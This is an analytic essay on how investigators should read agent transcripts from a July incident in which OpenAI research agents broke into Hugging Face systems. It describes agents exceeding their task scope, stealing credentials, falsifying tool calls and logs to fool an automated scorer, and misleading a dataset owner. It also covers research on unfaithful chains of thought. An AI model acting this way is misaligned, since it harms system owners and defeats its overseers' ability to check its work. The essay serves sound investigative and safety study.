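During the first visit, METR had its analysis agents build software for navigating and reading transcripts. Ready-made tools can save some of that work. Docent, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, lets users search a collection of transcripts with a question in ordinary language and groups similar results. Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs, runs scanners over transcripts. A scanner can be a fixed text pattern or a question for a model, and users can compare its results with labels people have assigned.

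These tools make it much easier to find the passage behind a result. However, they rely on the same kinds of model that METR used, so Docent's summaries can also be too charitable to the agent. No single error rate applies to every investigation, because accuracy depends on the model, the question and the transcripts. For example, a scanner that is good at finding crashed software may often miss falsified tool output.

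### Checking the analysis before relying on it

Investigators can start by testing a sweep on known cases. They insert examples of the behaviour into copies of real transcripts, or use cases they have already found by hand, and count how many the model catches. Twenty examples at half an hour each take about ten hours to prepare. If the model finds 18 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so a test of this size is more useful for detecting a poor classifier than for confirming that one is good. In the July case, METR could also have planted the same passages in transcripts from Sol and from the research model, to see whether Sol missed more of them in its own. The main limit is that investigators can plant only behaviour they have thought of. METR did not know about the falsified tool calls until its last visit, so it probably would not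 have planted any.

A random sample that people label by hand has a better chance of revealing something unexpected. It also provides the error rates needed to correct a count. If it takes 15 minutes to understand one stretch of transcript, 200 stretches will take 50 hours, or 100 hours with two readers. A second reader is worth having when the material is as obscure as the July messages, because disagreements between the readers show how far to trust the labels. But if the behaviour is rare, a sample of this size will probably not contain it.

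A second model, from another developer, should then read at least the flagged passages and a random selection of the others. People can concentrate on the cases where the two models disagree. Besides cost, the obstacle is often permission, because a company like OpenAI may not want to send its transcripts to a competitor. The company could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own machines, if the model is capable enough. Agreement between the two models is only moderate evidence, because they may have learned similar habits from similar training data, and the same persuasive transcript may mislead both.

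Reversed prompts test whether the wording of a request has determined the answer. The investigators ask one agent for the best evidence that the July agent was deceiving Hugging Face, and ask a fresh agent for the best evidence that it was not. If each returns a confident case for its side, neither write-up is reliable by itself, and a person has to compare the passages they cite. For the pull request, asking for a description from the repository owner's point of view might also have helped. Reversing the prompt roughly doubles the model's work on the question, and it will not expose an error that both answers share, such as the belief that the message board could authorise a break-in.

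Every factual claim in an analysis should link to the raw lines that support it. A simple program can quickly check that each quoted passage appears in the transcript, which catches invented quotations. A person then has to read the passage in context. At ten minutes each, 150 claims would take 25 hours, so a team short of time should start with the claims that would change its conclusions if wrong. With links, a reader would have quickly found the invented differences between datasets. Links would have helped less with the pull request, because the first write-up omitted the point that mattered. Even the raw lines may be wrong if the transcript contains falsified tool calls.

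Finally, the team should keep a log of corrections, with the prompt and model behind each result, who found the error and which other results it might affect. Each entry takes a few minutes. METR admits in its appendix that its first visit included "some other sweeps we no longer recall", so nobody can tell what those sweeps looked for or missed. A log can also help the team estimate how many errors remain. Suppose two people check the same analysis separately, and one finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second person found half of the errors the first person found. If that is typical, their ten are about half of all the errors, which makes about 20 in total. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, as summaries that leave out the important point probably are.

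## Guarding against selected quotations and confirmation bias

A quotation can match the raw transcript word for word and still give a false idea of what the agents usually did. The 1,300 July transcripts hold about 3.9 billion tokens, assuming as before an average of three million each. Someone reading at random would need about 500 hours to find a phrase that occurs once in every 10 million tokens, but the phrase would appear about 390 times in the full set. Even a phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about four times, which is enough to supply the quotations for a news story.

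The count of 390 would also not be enough to tell how many agents used the phrase. All 390 uses could come from one agent that habitually repeats it. If they were instead scattered at random, at an average of 0.3 per transcript, about 26% of transcripts (1 − e^−0.3), or roughly 340, would contain at least one.

One quotation is enough to show that something happened at least once, or to refute a claim that it never did, but a claim about what agents usually did needs a count. The most striking quotations are especially poor evidence of what was usual, because the thirty most striking passages out of 100,000 are only the top 0.03%. A group of mostly harmless agents could produce thirty passages as chilling as the worst thirty from a group of mostly hostile ones.

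### How the July quotations reached the public

METR's analysis agents filtered the transcript entries before the investigators saw most of them. The investigators then selected more than 100 verbatim chain-of-thought excerpts for their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR picked the thirty it considered most important and paraphrased others.

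METR marks its paraphrases with curly brackets and puts angle brackets around any part it was unsure about. Other people tend to drop these marks when they retell the story. For example, METR paraphrases one agent as reasoning that it should not delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines because doing so "poses huge ethical risks". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) puts "huge ethical risks" in quotation marks without showing that the wording is METR's. The agent may have written something much like it, but the public can't check.

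METR left out at least one excerpt because it was too unsure of the meaning even to paraphrase it. In that excerpt, an agent seemed to doubt whether falsified tool calls would fool the scorer. The omission was reasonable, but if unclear and hesitant passages are the most likely to be left out, the agents will seem more decisive in the published excerpts than in the transcripts.

The opening figure of METR's report shows an agent finding the message board and joining the attack, with a quotation at each of three stages. METR notes in the caption that the quotations come from three different agents and illustrate a typical trajectory. The sequence of actions is typical, since most agents on the board joined the attack, but METR doesn't report how many agents expressed all three thoughts. If each thought occurred to 60% of agents, independently of the other two, only about 22% would have had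 all three.

Some quotations also appear more than once. METR lists five as evidence that agents would risk their own tasks for others, and all five seem to have appeared earlier in the report. One is a paraphrase that METR worded differently each time, so one agent looks like two. A reader who added the list to the earlier examples would count the same cases twice.

Shortening a quotation can reverse part of its meaning. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for treating the agents' language as a human drama. She reports him quoting an agent as saying "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice." In METR's longer version, the agent's gut says "don't throw away" its remaining budget. The agent then weighs fairness and the value of the experiment to others, and concludes "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". The shortened quotation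 therefore attributes to the agent's gut a conclusion that the agent reached by calculation. The longer text supports Olson's objection better than the version she printed. METR also notes that its analysis left unclear whether this agent went through with the experiment.

Axios also reports that an agent "was asked to accept 'permadeath,' while a peer argued its sacrifice could 'save hundreds.'" In METR's report, the two quoted phrases come from separate experiments with different agents, but the Axios sentence reads as if they came from one conversation. Axios then introduces one agent's argument for continuing (the task was impossible and its peers were doing it) as "the prevailing logic", while METR presents it as one agent's reasoning. The argument may have been common, but nobody has published a count.

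### Twenty wondered, three considered, none did

The explanatory website *The Hugging Face Incident* opens with a column of shrinking numbers. Its notes on these figures are more careful than the headline and show that the numbers are of different kinds.

| Line on the site | Source of the number | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 "broke out and started coordinating" | METR's figure for agents that used the message board | A rough count |
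| 700 hacked into Hugging Face | METR's classifier sweep, with a broad definition of taking part | A rough count of participants, including minor ones |
| 20 "wondered if it was wrong" | Transcripts in which the authors know of such a passage | A minimum |
| 3 "considered warning humans" | Quotations the authors have | A minimum |
| 0 did | METR's sweep of about 1,300 transcripts | No known case in that set |

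The share of attackers that had doubts could be well above the roughly 3% you get by dividing the 20 in the column by 700, because the 20 depends on how many relevant passages METR and OpenAI chose to publish. If OpenAI had allowed sixty verbatim excerpts instead of thirty, that count might have been higher with no change in the agents' behaviour. METR writes that many agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and that they sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but gives no number for either.

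The site's wording, "wondered if it was wrong", is also narrower than the note beneath it. According to the note, the 20 agents asked themselves whether they should take part in the attack, or in other cheating or hacking. The site's wording covers only moral doubts, but an agent might also ask this because it suspects the work will be useless.

METR's sweep found between three and six genuine examples of agents that considered warning humans, and METR printed quotations from three. The site's figure of three matches the low end of that range, but the site describes it as the number of quotations available. The zero is better supported because it comes from a search of the whole set, although it depends on Sol having recognised any attempt.

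The site introduces all these figures with "Of those thousands", meaning all the agents under test. But METR searched only the transcripts it had, nearly all from agents that had found the message board. It would be more accurate, and still quite alarming, to write that METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered telling a human and none that tried.

### How the wrong reading of PHASEONE survived

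Even a complete and accurate quotation can mislead if the investigator misunderstands a word in it. METR, for example, at first thought PHASEONE was a project phase, when it was an agent's name. The first agent to use the name, PHASEONE10841, took it from its task of attacking a program called PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer. A later agent with the same task and a much larger budget took a similar name and became the main coordinator. Most mentions of PHASEONE referred to this later agent.

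The mistake is easy to make because many messages fit the wrong reading. The first message on the main board began `zzHELP_PHASEONE`, which looks like a request for help with phase one. Later messages began `zzASSIGN_PHASEONE` or `zzCOORD_PHASEONE`, which look like headings for work in that phase. An investigator could read hundreds of these and become more confident in the wrong reading with each one, although nearly all of them fit the correct reading equally well.

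Bayes' rule shows why the extra messages should not have helped:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the message if PHASEONE is a phase / probability if it is a name)

Suppose the investigator starts with odds of 4 to 1 that PHASEONE is a project phase rather than an agent. Even 500 messages that are equally likely on both readings would leave those odds unchanged. In another message, PHASEONE introduces itself to PHASEONE10841 and writes that it has a large budget. If this message is 20 times as likely if PHASEONE is an agent as it is if PHASEONE is a project phase, the odds fall to 1 to 5. Searching for PHASETWO would have been another quick test, because a project with a first phase should eventually have a second.

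The misreading also affects how the incident looks, because hundreds of assignments under the heading PHASEONE suggest that the group had agreed on a staged plan if PHASEONE was a phase, but show one agent with a large budget handing out work if it was a name.

The July agents had the same difficulty with their own theories. Some thought that memory errors caused the container resets that kept interrupting them, but this idea lost support when others reported resets without heavy memory use. One agent predicted when the next wave of resets would come, and other agents quickly rejected its theory when the wave did not arrive. But the belief that a scorer would read their transcripts lasted for days, because the agents had no comparable way to test it. They kept repeating it to each other, which made it more familiar without adding evidence.

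An AI-assisted essay in the newsletter Contraptions calls this kind of mistake "narrative overcompletion". A real clue reminds people of a familiar type of story, and they then treat details from the story as if they came from the evidence. The essay applies the idea to the agents' theory about the scorer, to Patel's account of an agent "civilization", and to sceptics who see only an ordinary security failure.

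### What research on human experts shows

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It is harder to resist when the data allow several reasonable analyses, because an analyst can choose the one that gives the expected answer without appearing to do anything improper. But honest analysts can also disagree widely without this bias.

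Silberzahn and colleagues showed this in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), the human study behind the red-card experiment with AI analysts. Of the 29 teams, made up of 61 analysts, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Their estimates of darker-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from about 11% lower than lighter-skinned players' odds to nearly three times as high, with a median of 31% higher.

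The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or the league he played in. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise explained much of the difference in their results. So the study is strong evidence that reasonable choices can change an answer, but not that the analysts found what they expected to find. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so the direction of the result was more certain than its size.

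People investigating an incident have at least as much choice. Suppose a team can define "taking part" in two ways, count either agents or messages, divide by any of three totals, and use a strict or a loose classifier. Those choices alone give 24 possible headline figures. If the report gives only one, readers can't tell whether the other 23 would support the same conclusion.

In a 2006 experiment on how expectations affect forensic experts, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match in a real case years earlier. The examiners did not know they had seen the prints before. The researchers told them that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which implied that the prints did not match. Three examiners said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated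 the original judgement.

With five people, the 95% interval for the share who would change their minds runs from about 38% to 96%. The context was also unusually strong. In another study published that year, Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight pairs each from their own old cases, and added suggestive information, such as a claim that the suspect had confessed, to half of the pairs. The examiners changed four of 24 decisions when they had this information and two of 24 when they did not. The difference is small, and the two changes without added information show that experts can be inconsistent even when nothing is suggested to them.

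Dror and Hampikian (2011) used DNA evidence from a real rape case. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that they could not exclude one suspect as a contributor to a mixed sample. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other examiners without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts. The study covered only one case and did not randomly assign who received the background information, so other differences between the laboratories could have contributed to the disagreement. But the mixed sample is a good comparison for the July transcripts, because both are ambiguous and an expert has to interpret them.

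Knowing about the attack could determine whether a reader takes the "less suspicious" remark as a plan to fool people or as a plan to get past a filter. Either reading could be right, but investigators need to know whether it came from the passage or from the background story.

### Expectations on both sides

METR and Redwood study how AI systems might deceive or escape control. This expertise makes their researchers likely to notice such behaviour, but it can also affect which questions they ask. METR used eleven of its twelve full sweeps to look for the attack, deception or tampering, or ways the agents worked together. Only the other sweep, on alerting humans, covered conduct that most readers would count in the agents' favour. METR lists no sweep for agents that refused to join the attack.

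The seven questions that METR had agreed with OpenAI partly explain this list, since they covered the agents involved and whether those agents had collaborated or hidden their actions. METR was clearly willing to publish findings that weakened the most alarming story, such as its finding that the agents' tampering was aimed at an automatic scorer and not at people. But evidence can still be missing because nobody asked about it. Up to 53 of the 533 agents that were on the board well before the attack did not join it, and their transcripts would be the natural place to look for restraint.

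METR prints one clear example of an agent that saw signs of the attack, judged it malicious and decided to keep away. Without a search of the other non-participants, we don't know whether it was a rare exception or one of several dozen.

Commentators who had expected such an incident face a similar risk. Contraptions argues that thezvi's analysis partly excuses the agents' mistake about the scorer on the grounds that a well-designed test might have included the check they imagined. If a correct belief shows that the agents reasoned well, and an incorrect one also shows this because it was sensible, then their beliefs cannot test how well they reasoned. The mistake may still have been sensible, but it should not count as further confirmation.

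Some critics also rule out evidence in advance. Higgins (2026) writes in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that AI cannot think for itself or "take independent actions". A person who starts from that premise will see any message, plan or refusal in the logs as the result of OpenAI's choices, so no transcript could change their conclusion. Higgins may be right that describing AI as independent helps companies avoid blame, but that does not show what the agents did.

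The same article is about later incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into government websites. Higgins infers from the lack of a ban on hacking that OpenAI "wanted to see if the agents would take that step", but the company could also have been careless. He is reading an intention into thin evidence, as he accuses others of doing with the agents. In his later article on the July attack, Higgins prefers to say that the agents were not properly restricted, "rather than 'cheating' or 'hacking'". Weak technical barriers did make the attack possible, but the agents' instructions limited them to one specified flaw, so they could be both poorly restricted and cheating.

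One episode is awkward for both sides. An agent found working email credentials on a computer that the group had taken over, and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent, posting as 38148C, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed. That name apparently belonged to the agent that had found the stolen Hugging Face credentials and devised the malicious dataset. The episode does not fit a picture of agents with no limits, or Higgins' claim that agents without proper restrictions will use "whatever means are available", since the email account was available and they did not use it.

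### Steps that make selection harder

A reviewer could replace the site's figure of 20 with a proper estimate of how many agents expressed moral doubt when they first learned of the attack on Hugging Face, and how many of those then stayed out of it.

Investigators should write down the question and the coding rules before they look for examples. Here the rules would say that "is this ethical?" counts as moral doubt, that "will this help my task?" does not, and that "this is out of scope" goes in a separate category. Investigators should try the rules on about 20 passages, revise them, and then leave those passages out of the final count. This takes a day or two and prevents the team from adjusting a definition after seeing which version gives the more striking result, but it does not ensure that the question is good. It also would not have helped anyone discover falsified tool calls, which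 METR did not expect. Investigators should still report such surprises and state that they found them while exploring.

The team then draws a random sample of agents and takes the passage in which each one first learned of the attack. Two people code the passages without knowing what the team hopes to show, which agents later joined, or which passages someone has already picked out as striking. If each coder spends 15 minutes on a passage, 150 passages would take 75 hours of work in total. If 30 of the 150 agents expressed moral doubt, the estimated share would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 27%.

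The coders' raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose each marks 20% of the passages as moral doubt and they agree on 129 of the 150, or 86%. Two people marking 20% at random would agree 68% of the time, because they would both say yes in 4% of cases and both say no in 64%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56

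A kappa of one means perfect agreement and zero means no more than chance, so 0.56 suggests that the rules need more work.

Blind coding is difficult with the July transcripts because the passages are hard to understand out of context. Dror and colleagues have proposed a partial solution for forensic laboratories, in which examiners record a judgement from the evidence itself before they receive other information. Coders could likewise judge a passage from the surrounding transcript first, then judge it again after learning about the wider incident, and keep both judgements on file. However, agreement between coders would not show that they were right, since both could mistake PHASEONE for a project phase.

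The published report should include random excerpts beside the chosen ones. If OpenAI allows only thirty verbatim excerpts, METR could use ten of them for passages drawn at random from the moments when agents learned of the attack, and label them as random. A passage drawn at random from a whole transcript would probably be tool output with no bearing on moral doubt. Including the random excerpts would leave room for ten fewer vivid examples. They would give readers a feel for ordinary reasoning, but they would probably miss anything that only 2% of agents did, since the chance of including even one such agent is about 18%.

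The team should also search for counterexamples as hard as it searched for examples. METR ran three sweeps for deception over the course of its visits, so a fair search for refusals and restraint would use the same model, similar prompts and as much time from human readers. Even if the twelve full sweeps had used all of METR's $400,000 of credits, each would have cost about $33,000, so OpenAI could have afforded another. METR more likely lacked time, since it already had sweeps it could not read. Even an equally thorough search may find fewer counterexamples, because an agent that joins the attack leaves hundreds of commands, while one that ignores an invitation may leave no comment at all.

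Finally, someone who disagrees with the team should choose some of the excerpts. OpenAI could give a critic such as Higgins and a commentator such as thezvi the same search tools, and ask each to choose five excerpts and explain briefly why they matter. This would be the hardest step to arrange, because both would need access to confidential transcripts, help in reading them and several days to do the work. Each would probably find something that METR had overlooked or thought unimportant. But the ten excerpts would still be selected quotations, and having two people with opposite views choose them would not make them better evidence of how often the behaviour occurred.

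## Inferring what an agent knew and wanted

Even with a fair sample of passages, investigators have to work out what each one shows about the agent that produced it. People who argue about the July attack often call this the question of "intent", but that word can mean at least four things: that the agent had a goal that organised its steps, that it knew a rule forbade them, that it was trying to mislead someone, or that it had a lasting disposition to act this way.

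| Meaning of "intent" | What in a log counts for it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that organises the steps | The agent tries several routes to one result, drops those that fail and stops when it has the result | It carries on in the same way when the result is already in hand or out of reach |
| Knowledge that a rule forbids the act | The rule is in the text the agent is working from, and the agent mentions it or works around it before acting | The rule was never in that text, or the agent had reason to think someone had given permission |
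| An aim to mislead someone | The agent chooses a false statement or disguise because of what a reader will conclude from it | The statement is an honest mistake, or the act would be just as useful with nobody watching |
| A lasting disposition | The behaviour recurs at a measured rate over many tasks, settings and runs | The behaviour disappears when one feature of the setting changes |

An agent can have a goal, know that it is breaking a rule, or intend to mislead someone, each without the others. If it deletes a database that it mistakes for a test copy, it has a goal but does not know that it is breaking a rule. If it breaks a rule and tells its user so, it is not misleading anyone. "Know" and "want" are shorthand here for how information and goals show up in an agent's conduct, whether or not the agent experiences anything.

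### Whether the agents knew the attack was out of bounds

One agent's chain of thought contains the sentence "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An agent that knew nothing about the limits of its task would be very unlikely to write that, so the sentence is strong evidence that this agent knew about them. Other remarks are vaguer. In a passage that METR paraphrases, an agent notes that its task does not tell agents to help each other and that the message board is therefore risky. The agent may have meant that using the board broke a rule, or only that it could not rely on what it found there.

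Bayes' theorem shows how much a vague remark should count. Suppose an investigator is 50% confident that an agent knew the rule, then finds a remark that is three times as likely from an agent that knew it as from one that did not. The odds go from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, so the investigator should now be 75% confident. Someone who started at 10% would reach only 25%. A second similar remark would take the first investigator to 90% if it were independent of the first remark. It rarely is, because the first remark stays in the text the agent is working from and makes similar remarks more likely.

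The factor of three is an assumption. Measuring it would require rerunning the task without the rule in the agents' instructions and counting how often they make such remarks.

METR checked 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described what they or others were doing as unintended. In its opening summary, METR says that agents realised the attack was "out of scope and unethical". In the detailed section, however, it says that many agents acknowledged the attack was out of scope and that they "sometimes" asked whether it was ethical. An agent can recognise that something is outside its task without judging whether it is wrong. There is good evidence that agents realised the attack was out of scope, but evidence that they considered it unethical exists for only some of them.

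During a run, an agent can also change what it treats as permitted. Venkatesh Rao, who writes the newsletter Contraptions, retells a passage from OpenAI's account in which an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead. It had the relevant information before the message came, but it may have accepted the message as real permission, or it may have been ready to attack anyway and used the message as a justification. The agent's steps between the message and the attack would help to separate these explanations, such as whether it checked who sent the message and whether the sender had any authority.

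### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

According to the first accounts, the agents wanted the test answers. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Fortune (2026) repeated this the same day. On 22 July Willison wrote that the model had broken in "so it could cheat on the test by stealing the answers". These three accounts amount to one source, because only OpenAI had the transcripts at that point. OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack only one day before its announcement.

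Five weeks later METR concluded that learning how the scorer worked had been the more important motive. The best evidence is that the agents already had the answers. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent posted that the flags could probably be worked out from public information. Another later extracted its real flag and confirmed that it matched the value worked out this way. But the agents wrongly expected a model to find where the flag first appeared in their transcripts and fail any agent that had got it by the wrong route, so they thought they needed a way to make it look as if they had obtained the flag honestly.

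The agents' conduct closely fits this false belief. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag too early, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. An agent that only wanted the answer would have no reason to avoid looking at the flag. One agent that had not yet seen its flag asked whether it could use falsified tool calls to stage a capture. The agent that had published the technique said yes, but advised testing it on something harmless first, because a failed attempt might spoil the other agent's clean record.

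METR's motive labels support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. They attribute an interest in the scorer to roughly 60 of 100 agents and an interest in solutions or transcripts to roughly 30, but METR had no time to inspect them closely. If 16 of the 60 had in fact mainly wanted solutions or transcripts, that motive would be the more common one. Mislabelling about a quarter of the 60 is quite possible, since METR itself considers the two motives often ambiguous. But some of the 30 may have wanted transcripts to learn about scoring, which would strengthen METR's conclusion. The labels also cover only one hour on the morning of 11 July, and agents that joined earlier or later may have had other reasons.

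Some important agents only partly fit the main finding. JAN183411, which first got Hugging Face's servers to run commands, reasoned that it "could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task". That is closer to looking for a solution than to studying the scorer. The message board's main coordinator, which did not lead the attack, wanted details about the scorer, as other agents did. But it also hoped that Hugging Face's machines were serving the ExploitGym targets, which would let the agents swap in easier ones. It had other agents look for a connection, and after they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This is consistent with swapping targets being its main reason for taking part, but its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

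METR says that the agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help and were acting on a broad hope of finding something interesting. Its model tagged 44 of the 100 agents with opportunistic exploration and 66 with a general interest in infrastructure or credentials. If an agent was looking for anything useful, there may be no fact about whether it wanted answers or information about the scorer.

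METR's report gives an entirely different reason for the break-in from the one first given, but OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fast Company Middle East's *We finally know more about OpenAI's rogue-agent incident* wrongly attributes the new reason to both reports. The reports disagree partly about what counts as a solution. An agent could copy a transcript of another agent passing the same task honestly, but could also use it to learn what the scorer accepts.

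A count of what agents searched for once inside Hugging Face would be better evidence of what they wanted than labels for their reasons. Searches for their own task numbers would support the view that they wanted solutions, while searches for the scoring program would support METR's reading. METR or OpenAI could make this count, because the commands are in the transcripts. If the agents wanted answers, keeping the answers further out of reach would remove the reason for the attack. If they wanted to satisfy an imagined reader, telling them truthfully that nobody would read their transcripts might have ended the search on the first day, though it would also have produced a batch of fraudulent passes.

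### Whom the agents were trying to mislead

A falsified record misleads anyone who relies on it later, so investigators need evidence of the agent's reasons to establish its intended target. In July the agents often wrote whom they were trying to mislead. One considered planting a clean-looking fake log and wrote, "If evaluator later collects it, scorer may prioritize it!" In every case that METR saw, the written reasons for tampering with transcripts concerned the automated scorer. OpenAI reports the same pattern from its own review. It describes the models as highly explicit about these attempts and found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers".

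The agents also made little effort to doctor their chains of thought. This is weak evidence that they weren't also trying to fool people. A person reading the full transcript would find the whole plan written out, but so would a model, and the agents were certainly trying to fool a model that read it.

A few passages do concern people. Besides the disguised pull request, METR describes an agent that uploaded a malicious settings file with a note calling it a test. Another agent, seeking access to a dataset, chose the more established-looking of its stolen Hugging Face accounts because the dataset's owner would be more likely to approve the request. This is one of the clearer cases of an agent trying to mislead a person, because it gave its reason before acting and the plan depended on the owner taking the account at face value. A further agent considered keeping a method off the message board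 "to avoid swarm and service patch". It seems to have wanted to keep heavy use from alerting the people who could fix the flaw, but this involved no false statement.

The agents seem to have been trying mostly to hide things from a scorer, but they did sometimes try to deceive people at Hugging Face. Any estimate of how rare those attempts were depends on whether an agent with that aim would have written it down.

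### How far to trust a chain of thought

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a proposed framework for investigating incidents, recommends using chains of thought to identify causes. It cites a test in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. However, a chain of thought can omit something that influenced the model.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and R1's in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks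 in six settings, each with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the settings its chain of thought mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

Both models are now very old, and the hints were easy to use. A model can accept a professor's suggested answer without writing out any reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued later in 2025 that a chain of thought is much more informative when the task is too hard to do without one, and their experiments supported this. The July attack was such a task, because the agents had to keep track of credentials, files and half-finished exploits over thousands of steps. Much of the plan therefore had to appear in writing somewhere.

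Training can weaken this evidence. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which is a reason to trust the July transcripts more. But nobody outside the company can run Chen's test on the research model, because OpenAI has deactivated it.

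If an agent never mentions wanting to fool people, that is only weak evidence that it didn't want to, but silence across a large group is stronger evidence. Suppose an agent with this aim would mention it 25% of the time, as Claude did with the hints, and an agent without it never would. An investigator who thought there was a 50% chance that an agent had the aim should still think there is a 43% chance after finding no mention of it. But if 130 of the 1,300 agents had the aim, about 32 of them should have mentioned it. METR calls such reasoning very rare and prints about five examples, which suggests that the aim was uncommon. This argument fails if the research model generally didn't write about human reviewers, because the agents' silences would then all have the same cause. It also fails if the analysis agents missed many of the mentions.

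The most useful passages an agent writes state a plan that it then carries out. In one example from METR, a shared file had vanished from a cache and the agent responsible for it was not answering. A teammate recalled how another agent had handled a similar case and wrote "We should mirror… announce countdown." It then announced a countdown on the message board, received no veto and uploaded its own copy. The teammate wrote the plan before it knew the outcome, the plan included steps it might have failed to take, and the board separately records the announcement. The text therefore very likely had something to do with the agent's goal. Even if some hidden process produced both the text and the action, the text correctly described what that process was about to do.

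An exclamation such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" is much weaker evidence, because it fits almost anything the agent might do next. It shows that the agent recognised the board as important. An explanation given afterwards is even weaker evidence of a motive. By then the agent has seen the outcome and is often answering a question, as the Replit agent was when it said it had panicked. Investigators also can't draw a prediction from the explanation to check against later steps.

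Agents do not always carry out the plans they write down. One promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Investigators can measure how reliable such statements are by sampling stated plans at random and checking what followed. Suppose agents that state a plan to upload a file do so within the next 20 steps in 80% of cases, and agents that state no such plan do so in 5%. A stated plan would then be a reasonable guide to what happened after a transcript breaks off. The comparison would not show that the written plan caused the upload. Testing that would require changing the text and rerunning the agent.

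### From a goal to a disposition

An agent can behave in a goal-directed way because training rewarded that behaviour, without representing the reward. OpenAI found several cases in the research model's training that could have had this effect. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it access the original, which it copied exactly, and it received a positive reward. Cheating of this general kind increased over the training runs that contributed to the July model. In one of these runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

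This history makes a disposition more plausible than the July transcripts alone could, because it covers other tasks and an earlier period. The disposition also seems to depend heavily on the setting. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. It also reports the hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure with a production set-up, though it names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. The findings suggest that this model often looks for unintended routes when it is blocked, has a long time to work and has few instructions against doing so. They give less support to the broader claim that the model tends to break out.

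Flexible behaviour helps distinguish a goal from a fixed habit. Near the end of its budget, the agent that invented the "trip-wire" scripts for studying the scorer considered a more ambitious version. It estimated that the new script could help in under 5% of cases and carried perhaps a 20% risk of making the agent fail its task. It deleted the trip-wire minutes before submitting. A fixed habit of tampering would not explain why it stopped when the risks outweighed the benefits.

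### Lessons from research on apes

The most developed sceptical argument is in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published a year before the attack. They compared research on "scheming", which they defined as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach human language to apes.

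The ape researchers were sincere and often had striking examples. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan. Some people took this as a name she had invented, but she might just have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who ran a project with a chimpanzee called Nim, at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim's teachers had largely prompted his signs, and that he often copied theirs.

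Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes. It relies too much on anecdotes, which show that a behaviour can occur but not how often or why. Many studies lack a control condition. If researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and it breaks a rule, they need to know what it does without that instruction before they can attribute the rule-breaking to the model. The field also lacks an agreed theory of what scheming is and what evidence would count against it. And researchers describe outputs with words such as "pretends" and "wants", which assume an explanation when the researchers should only be reporting what they observed. Their argument does not imply that scheming is impossible or that nobody should study it.

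Much of this applies to the July reports. METR had no control condition and could not query the main model. Most of its claims about ethics and concern for peers depend on selected passages, which are the evidence most like Washoe's signs. Agents often used the words "peers" and "collective" after reading messages in which other agents used them, much as Nim picked up signs from his teachers.

The comparison with Washoe is weaker for planning. Nobody could check what Washoe meant by "bird", but when an agent posted stolen credentials and said they worked, other agents used them to log in. When one agent described a way to falsify tool output, others followed its directions and got the predicted result. Outsiders can test what these messages said, and METR also had counts for some of the main behaviours. The objection about missing controls still stands, because nobody can tell from the logs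 whether agents with solvable tasks or no message board would have behaved the same way.

### Rao on narrative and Seth on experience

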